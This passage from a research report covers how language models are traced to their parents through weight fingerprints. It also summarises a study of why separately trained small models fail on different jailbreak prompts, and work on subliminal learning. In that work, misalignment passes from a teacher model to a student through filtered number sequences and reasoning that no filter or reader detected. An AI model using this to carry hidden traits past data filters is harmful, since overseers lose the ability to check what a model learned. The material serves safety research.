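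Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* applies the correction to the company's own claim. At their most similar layer, Solar and GLM had a cosine similarity of 0.99, but Microsoft's unrelated Phi model was about as similar to each of them. The average Pearson correlation between Solar and GLM was only 0.01. INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, had a correlation of almost exactly 1 with its parent. Fine-tuning had altered more than 90 percent of these weights in the first few layers, so INTELLECT-3's makers had not frozen them.

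Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. If Upstage had fine-tuned GLM, layer 10 of Solar should resemble layer 10 of GLM far more than layer 30 of GLM. But the average cosine similarity was 0.95 for matching layers and 0.94 for the rest.

Upstage defended itself at a public session on 2 January, attended by about 70 industry and government officials, according to Digital Today. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints. The error started high, as expected of random weights, and scores on a standard knowledge test rose during training. This was the best evidence Upstage offered, because a company that had fine-tuned GLM would have had to forge the early records.

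Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. Kim noted that LayerNorm weights make up about 0.0004 percent of the model and concluded that the other 99.9996 percent was completely different from GLM. But Ko had compared only the LayerNorm weights, so the comparison was no evidence about the rest. Kim also noted that Solar Open's vocabulary of 196,000 word fragments shares only about 80,000 entries with GLM's. Developers can, however, change an existing model's vocabulary. When Rakuten built an earlier model, RakutenAI-7B, on Mistral's weights, it extended the vocabulary from 32,000 entries to 48,000, according to NVIDIA's description of that model.

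Upstage had reused some openly licensed code for running the model, and it corrected the attribution. That code can run weights from any source, so reusing it doesn't show where Solar's weights came from. Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before checking further. Sionic AI concluded in its correction that the LayerNorm evidence cannot distinguish Solar and GLM from two independent models, but added that LayerNorm weights alone can't settle whether Solar was derived from GLM. Together with Upstage's training records, the evidence strongly favours a separate pretraining run.

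### What a fingerprint measures

LayerNorm weights made a poor test because they end up with similar values in separate training runs. A good fingerprint differs between separate runs but barely changes when someone trains a finished model further. Researchers usually take fingerprints from the large weight matrices, which hold most of a model's weights and start out random.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares two models by the sizes of their matrices. The size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For each type of matrix, the sizes at every layer form a profile. If the models differ in depth, the researchers stretch the shorter profile to match the longer one. Their score, Trace, is the correlation between the two models' profiles, averaged over the types of matrix.

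They tested Trace on more than 110 pairs of models. Base models and their official post-trained versions scored at least 0.997 in the examples they list. The signal also remained detectable after quantization, merging, training on another model's outputs, and pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero.

Trace also detects similarities that don't come from descent. Models of different sizes from the same series generally scored higher than models from unrelated developers, and pairs drawn from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 fell in between, averaging 0.479. If Alibaba trained these models from separate random weights, they are separate lineages that share a developer's methods. Several older fingerprints give such pairs scores close to those of unrelated models, which is correct for counting lineages, although Chen and colleagues consider it a weakness. An intermediate Trace score suggests similar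 methods, and only a score close to 1 suggests shared weights.

A second measure in the same work shows how much post-training changes a model's weights. It compares the main directions of two models' weight matrices and averages only the worst-aligned ones, so even a local change lowers the score. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a tenth of a small instruction dataset gave a score of 0.976 against the base, and using the whole dataset gave 0.889. Meta's own assistant version scored 0.814. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model, scored 0.184 against its base, although its Trace score was still 0.999. Heavy post-training can thus change some parts of a model a lot without hiding its ancestry. These scores measure only weights, so a low one does not establish that the model now fails on different inputs from its base.

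*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for an existing test of whether two models are related, which compares their outputs instead of their weights. Across 176 language models, the test missed 14 of 160 true base-and-derivative pairs (9 percent) and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. That is accurate enough to check a single suspicion such as Ko's. The test would be less reliable for searching all of Hugging Face, because the same rate of wrong matches would produce about 400 in every million unrelated pairs.

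### Telling parent from child

Most fingerprints give the same score whichever order the two models are compared in, so they can show that the models are related but not which one descends from the other. Release dates settle the direction for Rakuten AI 3.0, because DeepSeek-V3 came out more than a year earlier. Dates help less with a large family of fine-tunes whose uploaders left out the tags. Direction matters because a model can inherit its parent's flaws but not those a sibling picks up in fine-tuning.

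Li and colleagues use a third model from the same family, which they call a witness, to infer which of two models is the parent. Suppose two models descend from one parent, and fine-tuning moved each the same distance in unrelated directions. The angle between the two children, measured from the parent, is 90 degrees, a cosine of 0. The angle between the parent and the other child, measured from either child, is only 45 degrees, a cosine of about 0.71, because reaching either of them means undoing the child's own fine-tuning. The model with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent.

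More generally, let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two children's changes, and let λ be the size of the tested child's change divided by the size of the witness's. Then

cosine measured from the parent = ρ

cosine measured from the child = (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

The second cosine is larger whenever ρ is less than λ/2. Real fine-tunes usually meet this condition easily. Across the language models in the study, the average cosine was 0.023 measured from parents and 0.553 measured from children. The test can fail when the witness has changed much more than the child. If the child's change is a tenth the size of the witness's, ρ must be below 0.05 for the test to work. It can also fail when both models were trained on similar data and so changed in similar directions.

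| Task for language models | Result |
|---|---|
| Pick the parent in a known pair, one witness | 95.3% correct |
| Same task, averaging over all available witnesses | 99.4% correct |
| Pick the base model of a family | 15 of 16 families |
| Tell a parent and child from two siblings | 82.4% balanced accuracy |

A variant that compares only the strongest directions of change found the base in all 16 families but was slightly worse at picking the parent with one witness. The direction of descent is easier to establish than the exact shape of a family tree, as the lower figure for siblings shows. Li and colleagues took their correct answers from Hugging Face's tags and descriptions, so any mistakes there affect the scores. The method needs a set of models already known to be related, and the researchers did not test it on deliberately disguised models.

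None of this helps when a product's weights are secret, but some APIs return the probabilities that a model assigns to given text, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses these to infer a model's parent. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and models later fine-tuned from it tend to keep part of that increase. In 25 small family trees built for the study, the main method identified the correct parent 74 percent of the time with the actual training examples and 56 percent of the time with similar but unused ones. Guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time in a tree of seven models. The method also needs a list of all the tasks used in fine-tuning, which a customer of a product like Composer 2 is unlikely to have.

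### Whether open weights displace new pretraining

HUMAIN had pretrained a model of its own before it adapted MiniMax's. In August 2025 it released ALLaM 34B, an Arabic model that it had trained from scratch in Saudi Arabia with more than 120 specialists, according to Huxiu. This suggests that HUMAIN could afford a pretraining run, but its flagship thirteen months later was a derivative of MiniMax's model.

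HUMAIN had good reasons to adapt MiniMax M3. HUMAIN M3 appeared three months after its base. Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026) reports that it averaged 89.4 percent on seven Arabic tests whose results HUMAIN published, 9 points above the base and about 2 above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

But ALLaM is weak evidence of what HUMAIN would have done without MiniMax M3. HUMAIN M3 has more than twelve times as many weights as ALLaM, and pretraining a model that large would have been a far bigger project. HUMAIN might have trained a larger ALLaM, which would have added a lineage, or it might have adapted a different open model or rented a closed one, which would not. The release of HUMAIN M3 also doesn't prove that the company has given up pretraining, since it could continue developing ALLaM as well.

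Renting access to models had become less attractive to governments by then. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, and access did not return until July. A government that wants a model no foreign supplier can switch off has to choose between adapting an open one and pretraining its own.

Other organisations have moved in different directions.

| Organisation | Earlier model | Later model |
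|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN | ALLaM 34B, own pretraining | HUMAIN M3, from MiniMax M3 |
| Upstage | SOLAR 10.7B, from Mistral-7B | Solar Open 100B, own pretraining |
| Rakuten | RakutenAI-7B, from Mistral-7B | Rakuten AI 3.0, very probably from DeepSeek-V3 |
| Singapore's national AI programme | SEA-LION, from Llama | Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, from Qwen3-32B |

Rakuten and Singapore each replaced one borrowed base with another, so the switch itself displaced no pretraining run. Upstage went the opposite way from HUMAIN. The European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* entry lists Mistral-7B as the base of Upstage's December 2023 model, and two years later the company was pretraining its own. Working on a borrowed base may have helped its engineers learn how to do this. Upstage has since trained a successor, and the *Solar Open 2 250B* model card reports about 12 trillion tokens of pretraining and 2 million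 GPU hours. At an assumed $4 per GPU hour, the computing would cost about $8 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments.

Upstage's case is also hard to interpret, because the Korean contest required training from scratch and helped pay for it. Without the rule and the money, Upstage might have kept adapting other companies' models. SemiAnalysis puts the contest's total budget at about $350 million and says that training a decent model from scratch may be cheaper than most people think.

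Broader counts don't yet show whether adapting open models is displacing pretraining. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that the number of national model projects building on open weights more than doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026, according to Wallstreetcn. But government-backed AI projects were increasing overall, with 41 new ones in the first half of 2026, and some of the countries adapting open models would otherwise have had no national model. It would be easier to detect displacement by tracking organisations that had already pretrained a model and counting how many did so again and how many switched to someone else's base.

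## One hundred and fifty small models: shared training run against shared data

Comparing weights can establish that two models come from separate pretraining runs, but not that they fail on different inputs. Commercial models are poorly suited to testing whether separate runs lead to different failures, because any two usually differ in size, design, data and post-training at once. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using small models that differ only in known respects. They tested whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model that fails on the same jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

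### How the researchers made the models

The base models came from *DataDecide*, for which Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had pretrained 1,050 models to find out whether small experiments can predict which training data will produce the best larger model. The suite comes mainly from Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, and combines 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes and 3 seeds. A data recipe is a collection of text and its makers' choices about filtering it, removing duplicates and mixing in other sources.

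Chang and colleagues used the largest models in the suite, which have 1 billion weights and were each trained on 100 billion tokens. There are 75 of these base models, one for each combination of 25 recipes and 3 seeds. The three models that share a recipe have the same design and settings and differ only in the seed, which fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data.

The researchers then post-trained every base model the same way, following the published Tülu 3 method. Each model learned first from example conversations, some of which show refusals of harmful requests, and then from pairs of better and worse answers. They post-trained each base model twice, with seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

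In the study, twins are two models built on the same base model that differ only in the order of their post-training examples. The 150 models form 75 pairs of twins, 300 pairs from separate pretraining runs on the same data recipe, and 10,800 pairs from separate runs on different recipes. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can make something like a twin, but a separate run on the same data requires a fully open release.

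Different recipes still share a lot of text. Some use the same corpus but leave out one ingredient, such as code or Reddit posts. Others keep only the documents that a quality filter scores highly, or mix two corpora in different proportions. Chang and colleagues sort the 25 recipes into five groups by source, and at least four of the groups contain text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

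### Measuring which prompts a model fails on

Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, for about 9.6 million responses in total. A classifier called WildGuard labelled each response as a refusal or not, and the researchers left out incoherent responses. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its responses that were not refusals, so 14 out of 20 gives a rate of 0.7. Each model has a list of 3,212 rates, and the study compares two models by the Pearson correlation between their lists.

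This correlation depends on which prompts a model fails on most, not on how often it fails overall. Suppose one model's failure rates on three prompts are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and another's are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The second model fails more often, but the correlation between the two sets of rates is 1.

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a rate. A model that would fail half the time in the long run might easily fail 8 or 12 times out of 20, so even two identical models would not reach a correlation of 1. Chang and colleagues correct for this noise with a formula from 1904:

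corrected correlation = r / √(ρₐ ρ_b)

Here r is the observed correlation, and ρₐ and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two models' lists. To estimate a model's reliability, the researchers split its responses to each prompt into two halves and calculate the correlation h between the halves. Twenty responses are less noisy than ten, so they adjust the result upwards:

ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

In the most closely studied data recipe, the reliabilities were around 0.945 and the observed correlation between twins was 0.930. Dividing 0.930 by 0.945 gives 0.984.

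The researchers also had a good test of the correction, because they repeated the post-training of twelve models with the same seeds and changed only how they spread the work over the processors. The observed correlation between the old and new versions was 0.945, and the corrected correlation was 0.9999.

### The run mattered more than the data

Twins, which share a pretraining run, had an average corrected correlation of 0.984. Separate runs on the same recipe averaged 0.811, and separate runs on different recipes averaged 0.779. A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

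The averages followed this order for all 25 recipes. Twins were also clearly more similar than other models when compared pair by pair. The least similar twins had a correlation of 0.966, compared with 0.857 for the most similar separate runs on a shared recipe.

| Measure | Twins | Separate runs, same recipe | Separate runs, different recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation of non-refusal rates | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
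| Failure rate on the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first model | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Chance that a prompt which reliably works on one model reliably works on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Prompts that reliably work on both models | 16.2% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

In the table, a prompt "reliably works" if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten.

A model's failures are distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs and searched the other 75 models for the one from the same run by comparing their lists of failure rates. They found it every time, and 98 percent of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. They were less successful at identifying the data recipe of a run they had held back, getting 24 of 50 attempts right, compared with about 2 expected from guessing.

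The data had more influence on how often a model failed. Chang and colleagues estimated that the data recipe accounted for 49 percent of the variance between models in average non-refusal rate, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent. These shares are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the recipe's share runs from 12 to 70 percent, and when a different classifier labelled the responses, the recipe's share fell to 23 percent and the run's rose to 49 percent. The recipes' average failure rates were also fairly similar, ranging from about 25 to 35 percent after a correction for WildGuard's mistakes.

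### Repeating a run from the same seed

Repeating a training run with the same seed, data and code may not recreate the same model, even if the seed fixes every random choice. GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, and rounding then makes the results differ slightly. In a short test, Chang and colleagues started runs from identical weights and found differences of about 2.5 parts in a million after the first training step and about 2 percent after 100 steps.

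They then repeated one full run twice with its original seed. Each repetition took about 745 GPU hours, or roughly four days on eight GPUs. By the end, the distance between a repeated run's weights and the original's was 94 percent of the distance between runs with different seeds.

The models' failures had also diverged, almost as much as they did between runs with different seeds. Models built on the original run and its repetitions had an average failure correlation of 0.844 with one another. For the same data recipe, the average was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for twins, so using the same seed closed only about 18 percent of the gap. Two further runs copied either the starting weights or the data order of an existing run, but not both, and neither change detectably raised the correlation. Twins resemble each other because they share trained weights, and sharing only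 a seed has a much smaller effect.

So even if a developer publishes a model's data, code and seed, someone who repeats the training run will probably get different weights with their own pattern of failures. The repeated run would not meet Zhu and colleagues' definition of independence, which requires separate random starting weights, but the resulting model behaves much like one from an ordinary separate run.

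### How much protection a separate run gives

A correlation of 0.811 is clearly lower than 0.984, but it is still high. By the effective-number formula, ten post-trained copies of one run are equivalent to barely more than one fully independent model, ten separate runs on the same data to about 1.2, and ten separate runs on different recipes to about 1.25.

A more direct measure gives a similar result. For each model, Chang and colleagues picked the tenth of prompts on which it failed most often and checked how often other models failed on them. They chose these prompts using half of the first model's responses and measured its failure rate on the other half, so that chance failures would not inflate the rate. A model from a separate training run on the same data failed 93.1 percent as often as the first model. An attacker who had found the most effective prompts for one model would succeed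 only about 7 percent less often when using them on the other.

Models from separate runs of the same recipe mostly differ in how strongly they resist a prompt, and complete reversals are rare. Only about 0.2 percent of prompts worked at least 90 percent of the time on one model and at most 10 percent of the time on another from the same recipe.

The overlap among the most reliable prompts is also far larger than chance would produce. About 22 percent of prompts worked reliably on a typical model. If failures were unrelated, about 4.7 percent would work reliably on both models in a pair, but 13.2 percent did so for separate runs on the same recipe. Bommasani and colleagues' ratio of observed to expected joint failures is about 2.8 for these runs and 3.5 for twins.

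An operator could try to exploit the remaining differences by running two models and refusing a request whenever either one refuses. When Chang and colleagues tested this, pairing separate runs on the same data reduced the share of reliably effective prompts 1.28 times as much as pairing twins, less than the 1.5 times they had predicted.

Larger groups offer more protection against all the models failing together. About 6.8 percent of prompts worked reliably on all six models on one recipe, which come from three runs. Across 75 models, one from each run in the study, the figure was 0.5 percent. Part of this drop comes from requiring more models to fail. Few operators would pay to run 75 models on every request, and a system that refused whenever any of them did would also refuse many harmless requests.

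These results help answer how many shared errors a second run on the same data would remove in a language model, which Cohen and colleagues' theorems left open. For jailbreaks on these small models, a second run removed some shared failures, but most remained. The experiment can't show that the pretraining data caused all the remaining failures, because the models also shared their safety training and some prompts are hard for any model to refuse.

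The figure of 0.811 can also replace a guess in the earlier estimate of Qwen's share of derivatives. If Qwen's 69 percent share in February 2026 came equally from ten pretraining runs, with a correlation of 0.811 between them, the effective number of suppliers would be at most about 2.5, compared with 2.05 when all Qwen models are treated as one. Extending a result about jailbreaks in 1-billion-weight research models to failures in general in Qwen models is a large step. Still, the calculation shows how little a supplier's separate runs add if their failures are this similar.

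### Testing one model and deploying another

A new run makes more difference to safety testing. The prompts include 91 types of attack, and a tester might want to know which is most effective so that developers can fix that weakness first. The most effective type was the same for both models in 67 percent of twin pairs, but in only 27 percent of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

Some of these changes may involve attacks with similar success rates, but the order also changed when the gap was larger. When one type of attack was 10 to 20 percentage points more successful than another on one model, the order reversed 2.2 percent of the time on its twin and 25.3 percent of the time on a model from a separate run with the same recipe.

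Comparisons between training datasets have a similar problem. A researcher might compare the safety of two recipes by testing one model from each. In this study, 23 percent of such comparisons reversed the order found by averaging all six models from each recipe.

A developer who reproduces a fully open model from its published data should therefore test the new model separately, even if the original has passed thorough testing. Most of the original's worst weaknesses will probably reappear, but their order of importance may change.

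### Removing what the models have in common

Any two models in the study would agree somewhat, because all of them tend to fail on the strongest attacks and refuse the most blatant requests. Jo and colleagues had shown how much these differences in difficulty can affect estimates of correlation. Chang and colleagues adjusted for them on 1,212 prompts for which they could estimate both the general strength of the attack and the general difficulty of refusing the request. They calculated these effects for each model, subtracted them from its rates and compared what was left.

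| Correlation on the 1,212 prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Twins | 0.98 | 0.946 |
| Separate runs, same recipe | 0.772 | 0.421 |
| Separate runs, different recipes | 0.741 | 0.365 |
| Gap between twins and separate runs on the same recipe | 0.210 | 0.525 |

Much of the similarity between separate runs disappeared, while twins remained almost as similar as before. Twins therefore share many particular failures beyond a general weakness to certain attacks, and separate runs share far fewer such failures.

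The larger gap is good evidence that a pretraining run affects a model in its own way. For these prompts, the adjustment raises the effective number for ten separate runs from about 1.3 to 2.1. This does not mean that separate runs give more protection than the unadjusted figures suggest, because an attacker can choose the attacks that work on every model.

Chang and colleagues traced part of the difference between runs to the models' internal activity. When a model processes a prompt, it produces a long list of numbers at each layer. Earlier research had found a direction in these numbers that corresponds to refusal, so a prompt's position along it indicates how strongly the model tends to refuse. The researchers recorded these positions in one model and imposed them, prompt by prompt, on a model from a separate run with the same data. This closed about half of the gap between how similar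 failures usually are across separate runs and how similar they are between twins. Assigning the positions to the wrong prompts made the two models less alike. At least in the one data recipe they tested, separate runs seem to differ partly in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal.

### Different safety data changed the result

All 150 models learned to refuse from the same examples. To test whether this mattered, Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples in Tülu 3 with the same number from other public collections and repeated the post-training on some of the base models. Among models that shared the new safety data, the gap between twins and separate runs was 0.178, almost the same as before.

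Two models built on the same base model but trained on different safety data had a correlation of only 0.558, while models from separate pretraining runs that shared the original safety data averaged 0.814. In this comparison, changing the safety examples altered the pattern of failure more than repeating all of pretraining did. The correlation fell further, to 0.470, when both the run and the safety data differed. Chang and colleagues had predicted a correlation higher than 0.558 for models from the same run, and they limit their main conclusion to models with the same post-training.

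Nearly all of the unexpected drop came from 2,000 prompts in the WildJailbreak collection. Tülu 3's original safety data included training examples from that collection, but the replacement data did not. On the other 1,212 prompts, models from the same run with different safety data had a correlation of 0.821, compared with 0.773 for models from separate runs that shared the original safety data. The safety data may therefore matter most for prompts that resemble its examples, while the base model may matter more for other prompts. This explanation is tentative because the test used three base models from one recipe and one alternative set of safety data.

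Twins are about as similar as two derivatives can be without being copies. Real derivatives of Qwen or Llama often differ in more than the order of their training examples, and a company that adds its own safety training could change a model's failures considerably. The experiment does not show what happens when someone fine-tunes a finished assistant on legal documents or factory records and leaves its safety training alone. It also doesn't cover traits that spread from one model to another through outputs, including weaknesses passed on by distillation.

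### Overlapping data and an unreliable classifier

The small effect of the data may partly reflect how much text the recipes share. The most unusual recipe keeps only the top 3 percent of a web corpus, as ranked by a classifier for educational content. Its models had an average correlation of 0.647 with models from other recipes, well below the overall average of 0.779. Separate runs of this recipe had an average correlation of 0.794 with one another, so changing the data had nearly as large an effect as changing the run. None of the 25 recipes concentrates on Chinese text or computer code, so the study doesn't show how much a greater contrast in data would add.

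Ai2's own OLMo 2 1B model went through almost the same post-training, but its pretraining differs from DataDecide's in more ways. Its average correlation with the 150 models was 0.636. This is only one model, and the result doesn't show which difference in pretraining was responsible, but it suggests that models with similar safety training can have an average correlation below 0.779.

WildGuard's errors also add uncertainty. It often labelled refusals as compliance, and so put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8 percent. A correction based on human labels lowered it to 27.8 percent. Twins write very similar responses, so the same labelling mistake could affect both and make their failures look more alike than they are.

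To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. By their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.635 for twins and 0.479 for separate runs on the same data. This difference of 0.156 is smaller than the 0.203 from WildGuard's labels for the same responses, and with only 100 prompts, the 95 percent interval around the 0.156 runs from 0.036 to 0.294. The gap between sharing a run and sharing data is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the classifier, but its size is less certain than the main results suggest.

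### Whether separate runs become more alike with size

Models with 1 billion weights are tiny by the standards of late 2026. Chang and colleagues needed several complete pretraining runs on the same data, and such runs take a lot of compute at larger sizes. They cite an earlier project in which each run of a 7-billion-weight model took about 15,000 GPU hours.

They repeated the experiment with smaller models on one recipe. The gap between twins and separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. They had predicted the gap would shrink steadily with size. The largest models had the smallest gap, but three sizes on one recipe are too few to show what would happen at 100 billion weights.

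Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, provide some evidence that separate runs do become more alike as models grow. They studied five sizes of model, from 14 to 410 million weights, with five runs of each size that differed only in the seed. At intervals during training, they compared the probabilities that the runs gave to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical:

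KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that two models give to token x, and the sum covers all tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens, and one model gives them probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. If the other model gives them 80 and 20 percent, the divergence is about 0.04. If it gives them 50 percent each, the divergence is about 0.37.

The runs became more alike at some stages of training and less alike at others. For roughly the first 16 steps they changed little, because every model still gave all tokens similar probabilities. Until about step 256 they quickly became more alike as they learned how common each token is, which doesn't depend on the seed. They then began using the surrounding text to make predictions and diverged sharply until about step 2,000, even though they were all getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models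 slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did and finished training about as far apart as they had started.

If larger models continue to converge faster, a second pretraining run of a very large model might add less diversity than Chang and colleagues found. But the runs converged unevenly. Their predictions became similar for common words and grammatical words such as "the", while their predictions for rare words ended further apart than they had begun. An average over ordinary text can therefore hide large differences on unusual inputs, including many jailbreaks.

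Fehlauer and colleagues used only 4,662 tokens of mainly English text, and their largest model was less than half the size of those in the main jailbreak experiment. They also studied base models, which have not been trained to refuse. A direct test would require at least two pretraining runs of a much larger model on the same data, followed by the same post-training.

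## Subliminal learning: how traits pass between related models

Models can also come to behave alike through distillation, in which one learns from another's outputs. Developers can filter those outputs to remove bad behaviour, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a trait can pass through data with no visible trace of it. In the experiments, traits passed between copies of one model but mostly not between models with different bases. Hidden traits would stay within a lineage if this held in general, but later experiments have found exceptions.

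### Numbers from a model that loves owls

Cloud and colleagues began with two copies of the same model. They told one copy, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every response that was not a plain list in the right format, then fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on the rest without showing it the instruction about owls.

When the researchers then asked the student about its favourite animal, it often chose owls. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when the teacher had no favourite. Training on the teacher's code instead of its numbers had a similar effect. *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

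The same method passed on misalignment. The researchers took numbers from a misaligned teacher, removed those with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a student on the rest. The student gave harmful answers. In a version closer to how companies use synthetic data, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked harmless, but the student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

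Cloud and colleagues found little sign that the filters had missed something. Language models asked to look for the trait in the data could not reliably find it, and neither could the researchers when they read many examples themselves. The trait also largely failed to pass to other kinds of model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Models fine-tuned from one open base also share a starting checkpoint, so traits may pass between them too.

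The signal may come from accidental links in a model's weights. Telling a model that it loves owls slightly changes which numbers it writes, and a copy of the model has the same link between those numbers and owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student. The student's preference shifted 1.9 times as much as it did without noise in a Gemma model, and 1.3 times as much in a Llama model. If the transfer depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it.

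### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved that when teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) sets out the core of the argument.

Let w be the weights of the shared base model and d the change that fine-tuning made to the teacher's weights. Let f(w) be the list of outputs that a model with weights w gives on the training prompts. If d is small, the teacher's outputs are approximately

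f(w + d) ≈ f(w) + Jd

The Jacobian, J, is a table with a row for every output and a column for every weight. Each entry is the rate at which its row's output changes as its column's weight increases. Jd is therefore the change in outputs that the teacher's fine-tuning caused.

The student still has weights w, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by Jd. Training tries to close this gap. It adjusts each weight according to how much the adjustment would help, which means multiplying the gap by the transpose of J (the same table with rows and columns swapped):

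student's step = ηJᵀJd

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To compare the step's direction with the teacher's change, multiply the two entry by entry and add the results:

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points against the teacher's change. That length is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs.

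If a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and d = (0.3, −0.1), the output changes by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the student's step is proportional to (0.1, 0.2). The dot product of (0.1, 0.2) and d is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, which is positive, as guaranteed. But this guarantee covers the weights taken together, not any particular trait. Here the student's second weight increases while the teacher's decreases, so if a love of owls depended mainly on that weight, the student would become less fond of owls.

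Even this guarantee doesn't hold for a student with a different base. Its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to owls, and its table is K instead of J. Its response to the teacher's change is proportional to KᵀJd, which can point in any direction. If the models differ in size, their weights don't even correspond.

### Where the argument stops holding

Real training takes many steps, and J changes as the weights move. The approximation also gets worse as the teacher moves further from the base. In Zhang and Chen's small networks, students learned more as the teacher's change grew, up to a point, and then learned less.

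Cloud and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits by copying only the teacher's extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning. It never trained on digits or on the teacher's answers about them. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tracked such a student through training. On 78 percent of steps, the direction that copied the teacher also improved digit recognition, but the average cosine between the gradients for the two tasks was only 0.0075. Accuracy still reached 55 percent on average, compared with about 10 percent from guessing. Many slightly helpful steps may therefore be enough to transfer the skill.

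Some changes to a teacher model never show in the outputs that its student copies. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained students only on its outputs for digits. A narrow, simple network picked up about 41 percent of the teacher's confusion, but two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, picked up essentially none, so a shared starting point is not always enough for a trait to pass.

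The owl teacher doesn't quite fit the derivation either, because an instruction in a prompt doesn't change the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) argues that the instruction acts like a fixed push on the teacher's internal activity, and that training reproduces that push in the student.

The proof also doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting points. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) concluded that shared starting weights were strictly required in a digit experiment. But *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) found in a similar setting that they were unnecessary as long as the two networks had compatible output heads, the final layers that turn internal activity into outputs.

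### Transfer between separately pretrained models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested which parts of a shared history matter in language models. The researchers mainly used versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model with 160 million weights, that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. Some published versions turned out to share starting weights that were supposed to differ, so the researchers trained two replacements. They also used 1-billion-weight models from DataDecide, the suite used in the 150-model jailbreak experiment.

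The researchers gave each teacher a favourite animal by fine-tuning it on sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", followed by the animal's name. Students then trained on 10,000 of the teacher's number sequences, while control students trained on numbers from a model with no added preference. They measured the probability each student assigned to the animal's name when completing 50 new sentences of the same kind. They repeated this with many training settings, for thousands of runs in total.

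The table shows the share of runs in which the student's probability was higher than every control student's. The gain is the student's probability minus its matched control's, in percentage points. The median gain covers only the runs that beat every control, so it overstates the typical gain when few runs did.

| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
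|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | |
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| **DataDecide, 1 billion weights** | | |
| The same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights, but not corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| Corpus, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 |
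| **Different designs** | | |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and DataDecide models | 14% | 2.5 |

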